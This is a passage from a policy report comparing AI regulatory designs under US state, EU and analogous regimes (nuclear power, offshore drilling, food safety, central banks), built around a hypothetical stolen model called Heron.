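California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves most of the judgement to developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, reports of critical safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires, while the attorney general handles penalties. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the emergency office also receives developers' summaries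 of the risks from models they use internally.

The law thus separates the office that receives accident reports from the official who can punish a developer for breaking it. This might encourage candour, as separating testers from regulators does. But it gives developers little protection, because the emergency office may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public records law.

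New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets the office write rules, review incident reports and collect its costs from developers. The office must consider passing incident reports on to the attorney general, who can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

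The New York law has a registration requirement that resembles licensing. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the law gives the office no grounds for refusing a developer whose statement is complete and true. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, which would be a small expense for a developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

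Neither state has assigned the job of deciding whether a developer's framework is good enough. In ARI's terms, officials can enforce compliance but not adequacy. A New York bill, described in Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), would have the new office set minimum standards, but it was still in committee in May. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will instead require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

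### A stolen copy of Heron

Suppose that on a Monday in February 2027, Larkfield discovers that an intruder has copied Heron's weights. Nobody has been hurt yet, but the intruder can now run Heron on private computers and train it to stop refusing requests.

The AI Act requires Larkfield to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But it defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft of model weights alone may not qualify. The code of practice does treat such a theft as serious, and calls for a first report within five days. If Larkfield has signed the code, the Office should know by Saturday. If it hasn't, its lawyers can argue that no report is due until the theft leads to one of the harms listed in the Act.

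California and New York would not require a report at this stage. In New York, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California's definition also depends on harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Under an earlier version of the New York bill, according to the New York State Senate's text, theft would have counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even with no injury. Lawmakers narrowed this in the final version, which left New York's law with the same gap as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law.

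Three weeks later, the thief uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Larkfield's reporting deadlines start only when it learns enough to connect the death with its model. It then has 72 hours to tell New York's office and 15 days to tell California's. If there is an imminent risk of further deaths or serious injuries, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. But the stolen copy runs on the thief's computers and sends Larkfield no logs, so the company may never find out, and the theft may be the only event it can reliably report.

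| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears of the theft, if nobody is hurt | The AI Office, within five days if Larkfield signed the code | Nobody has to | Nobody has to |
| Who hears of it after a death | The AI Office, without undue delay | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | The office in the financial regulator, within 72 hours |
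| Who can look into Larkfield's conduct | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | The attorney general | The new office reviews the report; the attorney general can sue |
| Who can order a stop | The Commission | Nobody, under this law | Nobody, under this law |

The police would look for the thief. Larkfield's framework has to describe how the company protects its model weights. The state attorneys general could examine whether Larkfield had followed the framework and seek a penalty if it had not. Neither state law requires anyone to establish how the theft happened. The AI Office could go further by questioning the company and testing what Heron can do without its safeguards.

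The Commission could order Heron off the European market, but this would be of limited help because the thief would still have the copy. It would help mainly if the thief was using the copy to look for ways past the safeguards on Larkfield's own service. It would also deprive defenders of a tool for finding the flaws that the thief was about to exploit. Hospitals and network operators would gain more from an early warning, so the lack of a duty to report a theft is more serious than the lack of a power to halt a model.

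The duplication is a less serious problem. After the death, Larkfield would report the same event to three offices on three timetables. It would also have to satisfy two American laws that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, require identical frameworks and transparency reports. One document could presumably serve both states. New York's office can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one exists and Congress does not override the state laws first.

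New York may be able to close its gap without a new law. The New York State Senate's text allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would make AI safer or more transparent. A rule requiring developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours, even if no one has been hurt, seems to fit that description.

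## Nuclear power and offshore drilling: separating regulation from promotion

Europe's AI Office answers to a commissioner who wants a stronger European technology industry, and CAISI belongs to a department whose mission is to promote American business. The United States and Japan once had similar arrangements for nuclear power, with regulation and promotion under the same body, and the United States did the same for offshore drilling. Both countries later separated the two roles. In 2026 the Trump administration recombined the offshore bodies, and the department that promotes nuclear power approved several private reactors itself.

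### A regulator that wanted reactors built

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, to help private companies develop nuclear power and also to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains why the AEC tended to put development ahead of safety. Officials could see whether companies were building reactors, while safety was largely a matter of judgement, so it was easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the plants, which is close to what Biber's model predicts.

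In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The commission was still considering the application when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. They also refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report.

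In the commissioners' defence, the permit was conditional, and the companies had to resolve the doubts before operating the reactor. But Harold Vance, one of the majority, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily have issued a permit at that stage, and said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

Congressional staff then studied whether to split the agency and advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress instead made the advisory committee permanent, ordered the AEC to publish its reports on licence applications and required a public hearing on every reactor. These reforms made it harder to hide advice about a particular plant, but they did not cover the AEC's own research, which caused the next conflict.

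### The cooling tests in Idaho

By the mid-1960s companies were planning much larger reactors. An AEC task force confirmed in 1967 that if a big pipe burst and the emergency cooling failed, the fuel could melt and break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that almost nobody had tested. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to test them, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to its favourite technology, the fast breeder reactor.

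In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency cooling water out of the core, and about 90% of the water escaped through the same break that had drained the original coolant. Nobody had expected this. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real cooling systems would fail, but the result cast doubt on the calculations the AEC was relying on for full-sized plants.

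The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, electricity companies were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. It issued interim cooling rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. It later held public hearings, which took up 135 days, exposed disagreements among its experts and led to small but important changes in the rules.

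This is strong evidence that promotion affected which research the AEC funded and what it disclosed, but weaker evidence that the AEC licensed dangerous reactors. Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, also credit the AEC's staff with demanding high standards over the industry's protests. Some of the pressure came from Congress, whose oversight committee wanted both the breeder and quicker licensing, and a separate regulator would have faced that pressure too.

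### The split and Three Mile Island

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. Critics of nuclear power, who had been comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, also supported splitting the commission, but they hoped for the opposite result.

President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

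The NRC inherited the AEC's rules, licensing work and hearing boards, along with its unsolved safety problems. The main change was that the commissioners who made the final decisions on safety no longer had a duty to get reactors built.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island investigated the NRC as well as the plant, and found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the agency's work. One of the NRC's commissioners thought it was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission also criticised the NRC for labelling safety problems "generic" if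 they affected several plants, which allowed it to license each plant without solving them.

Four years after the split, the regulator was behaving much as before. It had no formal duty to promote nuclear power, but it still had the old agency's rules and habits and a long queue of applicants. This counts against the idea that removing a promotional duty changes behaviour quickly, though four years may have been too short for the new agency to develop its own habits.

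### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, sat outside the ministry and checked the agency's work. Neither made the Tokyo Electric Power Company prepare its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami like the one that struck in March 2011, when three of the plant's reactors melted down.

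Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports its finding that the relationship between the safety agency and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture". The inquiry thought the causes of the accident were foreseeable and blamed both regulators. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) reproduces its conclusion that they had either deliberately postponed safety measures or put their own organisations' interests ahead of the public's.

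The Nuclear Safety Commission was meant to be a second reviewer, but it accepted the same omissions, so the two bodies tended to make the same errors. The warnings were less obvious before the disaster than they were to the inquiry afterwards, but that does not explain why neither regulator acted on any of them.

In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission outside the economy ministry. It issued stricter rules in 2013 and required every reactor to pass a new review before restarting. The first reactor restarted under those rules in August 2015. Operators have permanently closed about twenty reactors since the accident, including all ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time under the 2013 rules, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

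Supporters of separation would expect a refusal of that kind. However, the accident also changed public opinion and made courts more willing to halt reactors, so even the old agency might have become stricter. Separation also doesn't settle what kind of evidence a regulator should accept. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) discusses "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant that completes them as safe. Even an independent regulator could set the wrong tasks. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to nearby residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it.

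### Offshore drilling, divided and recombined

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The department began breaking up the service the next month, and by late 2011 it had divided the work among three offices that all still answered to the Interior Secretary. One collected revenue, a second handled leasing and environmental review, and a third regulated safety.

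The results were disappointing at first, and a clear safety mission was evidently not enough to make the safety bureau effective. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement.

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum recombined the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. In his order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argues that the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems, that coordinating them wasted effort, and that the disaster's root causes were mainly operational failures by companies rather than flaws in the old service's structure.

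The second argument is weak because companies can cause an accident that a better regulator would have prevented. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the merger, says in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the independent commission on the disaster found that combining leasing and safety had created dangerous conflicts of interest. Burgum accepts part of this reasoning, since his order keeps revenue collection separate to avoid such conflicts. But a leasing office that wants more drilling has much the same conflict as an office that collects the royalties.

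The argument about duplication is better. The bureaus shared regional premises, and their staffs needed to know about the same rigs. The merged agency could still separate its leasing and safety staff, and its director has nine months to establish "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

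An Interior Secretary divided the Minerals Management Service by order, and a later secretary could reverse most of that division the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is harder to abolish because Congress created it by statute, but a president can still change how it works.

### Does a regulator with no stake become too cautious?

A nuclear regulator takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for the electricity that a safe plant produces, so it may delay or refuse too much. President Trump made this criticism in a May 2025 order, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development", according to National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy*. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only a small number since (White House's *Ordering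 the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Only two reactors have both started construction and entered commercial operation since 1978, according to White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

Those figures measure how many plants companies built, which depends on much besides regulation. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1970s, construction costs rose, and companies cancelled dozens of orders. Walker and Wellock also record that licensing reviews were already getting longer around 1970, before the split, when the AEC still promoted nuclear power, and a court ruling in 1971 made it take its environmental reviews more seriously.

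Licensing the two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, took almost four years, but building them took much longer. Their owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. Licensing is a greater burden for new designs. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing its first design for NRC certification, which took from the end of 2016 to January 2023.

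None of this shows how much the money and time improved safety, but some of the delay clearly served no safety purpose. Contested hearings often took years, partly because they waited for the NRC's staff to finish the technical review. Under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), hearings will run alongside the review, and the NRC aims to finish most of them in about a year. Congress could have required these changes without giving the NRC any interest in the industry's success.

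Trump's order goes further. According to *Executive Order 14300* (2025), the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on an existing reactor's continued operation within a year, while cutting its staff. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues review five decades of NRC reform in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* and find real gains in efficiency from the current changes. But they recommend expanding the NRC's staff capacity and warn that further reform could damage the agency's independence and public confidence.

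### The promoter approves reactors again

A second order from May 2025 puts advanced reactors under the Energy Department instead of the NRC if the department has enough control over them and they do not produce commercial electricity (Federal Register, 2025). Trump wanted three such reactors to achieve criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

Four of the programme's reactors have reached a chain reaction, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Aalo Atomics, the company behind the fourth, did so eight months after breaking ground. Its test was at zero power, so the reactor produced almost no heat. The programme has therefore shown that the department can approve small experimental reactors quickly, but not yet that they can run safely and continuously at full power.

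The Energy Department succeeded the half of the AEC that promoted nuclear power. Its secretary had to meet a presidential deadline and also led the department that decided whether the reactors were safe enough, a position much like Strauss's in 1956. The danger is much smaller with a zero-power experiment, but the department's judgements will also count in commercial licensing.

Trump's order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to focus on new risks when it reviews a design that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has tested, rather than revisit those already addressed. The rule that followed in October 2026, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, is more cautious. Companies can cite the earlier approval as evidence, but they must show how it satisfies the NRC's requirements and account for any differences in the design or site. This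 could avoid needless repetition, but the NRC's review will add little if its staff simply trust work that the Energy Department did under deadline pressure.

The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs and important safety issues. The committee's chairman supports the change. The 1956 breeder reactor would probably still qualify for review because its design was novel.

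Trump made these changes without merging the NRC with the Energy Department. He also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

### Which jobs stayed together

All three reforms separated regulation from promotion or revenue, but left most of the regulator's own jobs under one roof.

| Reform | What left the regulator | What stayed together |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1975 | Research and development of reactors | Safety rules, licensing, inspection and enforcement |
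| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | The ministry's promotion of nuclear power | Safety rules, reviews and inspection |
| US offshore drilling, 2010–11 | Leasing and revenue collection | Safety rules, inspection and enforcement |

These cases therefore offer some support for separating an AI regulator from officials whose job is to help the industry grow, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the people who test Heron should work for the agency that licenses it.

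When Congress split the AEC, the national laboratories went to the agency responsible for developing reactors. The NRC set up its own research office, but the main test facilities belonged to the development agency. An AI licensing agency would face the same problem if Congress left CAISI in the Commerce Department, because it would depend on a department that promotes the industry for much of its evidence.

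## Food and chemical safety: separating science from decisions

Food and chemical regulators have argued for more than forty years about whether the people who judge a danger should work for the agency that decides what to do about it. Judging the danger, called risk assessment, means working out, for example, whether a weedkiller can cause cancer, at what dose, and how much of it people take in. Deciding what to do, called risk management, means choosing a response such as a ban, a limit or a warning label, and it involves weighing costs and benefits as well as science. In AI regulation, evaluation roughly corresponds to risk assessment, and licensing and emergency power to risk management. Standard-setting involves both.

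### The Red Book

In the late 1970s, critics accused US regulators of exaggerating the dangers of chemicals they had already decided to restrict. A bill introduced in 1980 would have created a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, whose rulings on disputed scientific questions would bind several agencies. An industry group proposed a part-time advisory panel. Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study the idea, which led to its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

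The committee behind it took the complaint about bias seriously. In 1979, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it was planning action against nitrite, a meat preservative, before its own scientists had been able to evaluate the key data. The committee therefore advised agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management. But it advised against moving assessment to a separate central body, for reasons given in the chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*.

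One reason was that the committee found no sign that separation produced better science. Some assessors worked alongside the people who wrote the rules, others in a separate office of the same agency, and others outside the agency. No arrangement was clearly better. The evidence was thin, because the committee relied heavily on its members' own experience and chose not to look at other countries.

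It had better evidence that separate bodies drift apart. In 1970 Congress created a research institute, NIOSH, to study workplace hazards and recommend standards to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. The two belonged to different departments. Until 1976 NIOSH chose its topics with little or no input from OSHA, and relatively few of its reports led to standards. OSHA eventually hired its own health scientists, so the government was paying for two sets of assessments. (Courts and disputes over cost also slowed OSHA down, so the split explains only part of its modest output.)

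The committee also thought that scientists and regulators needed to talk to each other. Regulators have to understand how uncertain an estimate is, and scientists have to know which limits regulators are considering before they can calculate how much each limit would reduce people's exposure. An agency that got its assessments from outside would still need scientists to interpret them.

The most fundamental objection was that assessment involves policy choices. Suppose a chemical causes liver tumours in mice at high doses. Assessors must decide whether such tumours count as evidence about people, and which curve to use to estimate the effect of much lower doses. The data are often insufficient to answer either question. When an outside panel reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) work on six chemicals in 1980, its members treated these as scientific questions, while EPA's staff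 thought the agency had already answered them by choosing caution in its guidelines. Moving the assessors elsewhere would give the same choices to another organisation, which, as the National Academies put it, "would then have to become politically accountable".

The chapter *Recommendations* proposed a procedural alternative. Before deciding, an agency would publish a written assessment that distinguished its scientific findings from its policy assumptions. General guidelines would settle the common assumptions in advance, and independent scientists would review each important assessment. The agency would have to respond publicly to their criticism but would not have to accept it. In an emergency, the agency could act first if it sent its assessment for review promptly afterwards. The Commerce Department's emergency order against Anthropic in June 2026 had no such follow-up review.

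Some evidence suggested that advice could work without a veto. From 1972 the FDA asked 17 outside panels to review the ingredients of over-the-counter medicines. They met in public and explained their conclusions at length. The FDA could reject their findings but seldom did, and manufacturers accepted almost all their judgements on safety. However, the panels took up to nine years and rarely threatened a major product. A review of Heron would have to finish within weeks and might threaten most of Larkfield's income.

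The committee did support one form of centralisation, in which scientists from several agencies work together on a single assessment. In 1980 a panel of 16 government scientists examined formaldehyde and concluded within about seven months that it caused cancer in animals that inhaled it. One agency then banned formaldehyde foam insulation, while EPA and OSHA declined to act. The agencies dealt with different exposures under different laws, and an election had just changed who ran them. Similarly, if one government laboratory tested Heron for everybody, a bank regulator and a hospital regulator could accept the same result and still reach different decisions.

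### Europe after mad cow disease

European governments had reason to separate the jobs after a food safety crisis. In March 1996, after ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE (mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people. Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both farming and food safety. In Brussels, the main scientific committee advising on BSE worked under the European Commission's agriculture department.

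In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives scientific advice but cannot approve or ban anything. The Commission had considered giving EFSA regulatory powers, but argued in a white paper in 2000 that this would dilute democratic accountability. So the separation was meant both to protect scientists from political pressure and to leave political decisions to politicians.

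Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must issue a scientific opinion when the European Commission asks for one on a matter within EFSA's mission. The European Parliament and national governments can also ask, and EFSA can issue an opinion on its own initiative. A panel of scientists prepares the opinion, and EFSA publishes it. The Commission then drafts a measure, and a committee of member states' representatives votes on it. They must take the opinion into account, but they can also consider matters such as cost, and can choose precaution when the science is uncertain.

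The procedure is shorter in an emergency. The Commission can provisionally suspend a food or impose conditions on it after consulting the countries concerned, but it must put the measure before the member states' committee within ten working days. This resembles ARI's proposed 72-hour rule for AI, except that national governments review the measure instead of a court.

### One weedkiller, several answers

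Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, put this system under its greatest strain. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

The two bodies had asked different questions. The cancer agency considers how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer in some circumstances, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people normally encounter. It puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate. It relied on published research, including studies of commercial weedkillers that mix glyphosate with other chemicals. EFSA was reviewing glyphosate itself for a decision on whether farmers could keep using it, and it considered unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. In 2016 a different WHO panel, which assesses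 residues in food, found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet, which did not contradict the cancer agency's finding.

But that doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because scientists asking much the same question also disagreed about how much weight each study deserved. The European Chemicals Agency also classifies substances by what they can do, regardless of exposure, and it decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification. Its experts confirmed this on 8 September 2026, Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, after reviewing a Ramazzini Institute study. In that study, rats that drank water containing glyphosate developed more malignant tumours, even at doses that EU regulators considered safe.

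EFSA's next review, in July 2023, found no "critical areas of concern". That finding depended on a threshold from pesticide law as well as on toxicology, because EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects every proposed use of a pesticide and would therefore prevent its approval. The same review identified a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and gaps in the data on consumers' diets.

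Member states voted twice that autumn, and both times failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal. The existing approval was about to expire, so the Commission renewed it on its own for ten years, until December 2033, relying heavily on the assessments by EFSA and the chemicals agency. EFSA's formal role was only to advise, but its opinion carried more weight because the governments that were supposed to decide could not agree. An AI tester without a veto might gain similar influence if ministers would rather not take responsibility for Heron.

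Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) reports that the campaign group was still waiting in late October for the EU's General Court to rule on its challenge to glyphosate's renewal. Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026) announces a separate lawsuit, accusing the Commission of refusing to carry out a final judgment the foundation had won over glyphosate's approval.

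### Did people trust the science more?

Any effect of separation on public trust is hard to isolate, because we can't observe a Europe in which the Commission kept its own food scientists. But the glyphosate dispute shows that separation does not end suspicion. In 2017 more than a million people signed an official EU petition to ban glyphosate and to base scientific assessments of pesticides only on published studies commissioned by public authorities instead of the industry.

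That complaint was about who had produced the data, and the division between EFSA and the Commission did not address it. A 2019 law partly addressed it by requiring EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit, except for confidential information, and requiring companies to notify EFSA when they commission a study. This makes it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome result.

AI testers depend on developers' evidence in much the same way. If Larkfield had to register its most important safety tests before running them, a government tester could ask about any that were missing from the company's report. Registration could do more for public confidence than moving the tester to a different department. It would be harder to apply to AI than to pesticides, though, because developers run informal tests constantly and a law would have to specify which ones they must register.

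### A science office inside the regulator

The United States mostly kept its chemical assessors inside the regulators, as the Red Book committee had advised. From its founding in 1970, EPA had a research office separate from the offices that regulate air, water and chemicals. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025) puts the research office's expected staff at about 1,900. From 1996 the office also housed the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a small programme that estimated how toxic chemicals were. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, EPA's website described this placement as "intentional", because it kept the estimates impartial.

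In July 2025 EPA announced that it was closing the research office. It moved some of the scientists into the regulatory offices and others into a new unit, opened that October, under the agency's head. A Senate committee had proposed ordering EPA to halt the reorganisation immediately, but its House counterpart supported the agency.

The case for the change was better than its opponents acknowledged. The House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026) cites earlier reports that the research office had become isolated from the agency's scientific needs. The Red Book committee had seen the same drift between NIOSH and OSHA. In April 2026, EPA's deputy head, Fotouhi, told the regulatory offices to make their own toxicity assessments (*Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, 2026). Fotouhi argued that such assessments require "science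 policy judgments", such as how large a safety margin to apply, and that the offices responsible for each law should make those judgments.

The Red Book committee started from the same premise but wanted common guidelines, published assessments and outside review as checks on those judgements. Fotouhi's memo lets each office choose how to make its assessments available and doesn't require outside review. ProPublica reported that Fotouhi had previously worked as a lawyer for a company that uses ethylene oxide, a sterilising chemical whose IRIS estimate the memo criticises. EPA replied that Fotouhi had met all ethics obligations.

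The new research unit is openly subject to political direction. Its top scientist, Maureen Gwinn, told Congress in June 2026 that she had written a memo to make sure its research was "in agreement with administration priorities", according to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026). She also acknowledged that some research touching on executive orders had been delayed. An advocacy group counted 61 peer-reviewed studies by EPA scientists in roughly the first four months of 2026, against 339 in all of 2024. That is a little over half the 2024 pace, although fewer staff and the disruption of moving would reduce output even without interference.

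Some findings have not appeared at all. ProPublica found that the administration had refused to publish an IRIS report finished in April 2025 on PFNA, a long-lasting industrial chemical. In August 2026, *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that EPA's latest air pollution data lacked a key part of the usual analysis.

However, not every departure from the old estimates is political. EPA has proposed dropping the IRIS figures from its formaldehyde assessment. Mondaq's *EPA seeks public comment on updated formaldehyde risk assessment under TSCA* notes that the agency cited concerns from two federal advisory committees. EPA still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk.

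EPA's research office was vulnerable inside the regulator because the head of the agency could close it. But an outside body might not have fared better. Congress created NIOSH by statute and it sits in a different department from OSHA, yet in April 2025 the US health department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, though it later reversed many of them. EFSA is safer mainly because the Commission cannot abolish it without the Parliament and the member states. CAISI, which had no statute setting out its responsibilities, has less protection than NIOSH or EFSA.

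### How dangerous is "dangerous"?

Ethylene oxide shows how a technical choice can involve a policy judgment. IRIS based its estimate of the chemical's danger on a statistical upper limit, the highest danger reasonably consistent with the data, instead of the most likely value. EPA now argues that this choice, together with the choice of curve, made the chemical look up to five times as dangerous as it is. Statisticians can calculate both numbers, but choosing between them depends on whether it is worse to tolerate a poison or to restrict a useful chemical needlessly.

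The same problem arises with Heron, which broke into 14 of 20 practice networks. The best estimate of its success rate is 70%, but with only 20 trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, even if the networks are a random sample of the relevant kind. If the standard treats a model as dangerous when it can break into 80% of such networks, Heron is below the threshold on the best estimate but above it at the upper limit of the interval.

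| Choice | Figure compared with the 80% threshold | Result for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most likely value | 70% | Below the threshold |
| Use the upper end of the 95% interval | 85% | Above the threshold |

More trials would narrow the interval, but testers would still have to decide how many attempts Heron gets at each network and how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities. They would also have to judge what success against a practice network implies about a real hospital, much as toxicologists judge what results in mice imply for people. The 80% threshold is also a judgement, because no experiment can settle how much risk is acceptable.

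The EU has tried dividing a decision of this kind between ministers and scientists. In 2021 EU agriculture ministers chose 10% as the largest acceptable reduction in the size of a honeybee colony exposed to a pesticide, and EFSA then wrote its guidance for assessing pesticides around that figure. The ministers made the value judgement openly, but EFSA's scientists still influenced it because the ministers relied on them to explain the options.

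A legislature could divide the work on AI similarly. An accountable standard-setter would choose the threshold and the degree of caution before any developer submitted a model. The testers would publish their best estimate, its range and the assumptions behind both. The testers' judgements would still affect the answer, wherever they worked. But if officials wanted to release Heron despite an upper estimate of 85%, they would have to change a published rule or explain the exception, rather than quietly ask the testers for a lower number.

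## Central banks: independence, supervision and emergency lending

Central banks are an obvious model for an AI regulator because few public bodies with so much power are as independent of politicians. In Britain, the Treasury sets a target for inflation, currently 2% a year, and the Bank of England, the country's central bank, chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister.

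### Why politicians gave up control of interest rates

The usual case for independence starts from a promise that governments find hard to keep. Cutting interest rates can raise employment for a while, mainly by causing more inflation than people expected when they agreed their wages. A government can therefore gain by promising low inflation and then breaking the promise. In a simple version of a model that the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government tries to minimise

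½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and *b* is how much the government values the extra employment. Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = *b*. But people see this coming, so πᵉ also equals *b*. Employment gets no boost, and the country has inflation of *b* for nothing. A central bank that cared only about inflation would choose zero, with the same employment.

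An AI regulator could face a similar problem. A government may promise in January to keep dangerous models off the market, then find in June that Larkfield's model Heron is ready and a foreign rival is close behind. If Larkfield expects the government to break its promise, it has less reason to spend money on safeguards. If the official in charge were sure to keep the promise, Larkfield would change its behaviour before anyone tested Heron.

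Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly worse growth or employment. Adam Posen objected that in some countries the financial industry is strong enough to resist inflation, and that its influence might explain both the low inflation and the central bank's independence.

### What an AI regulator could copy

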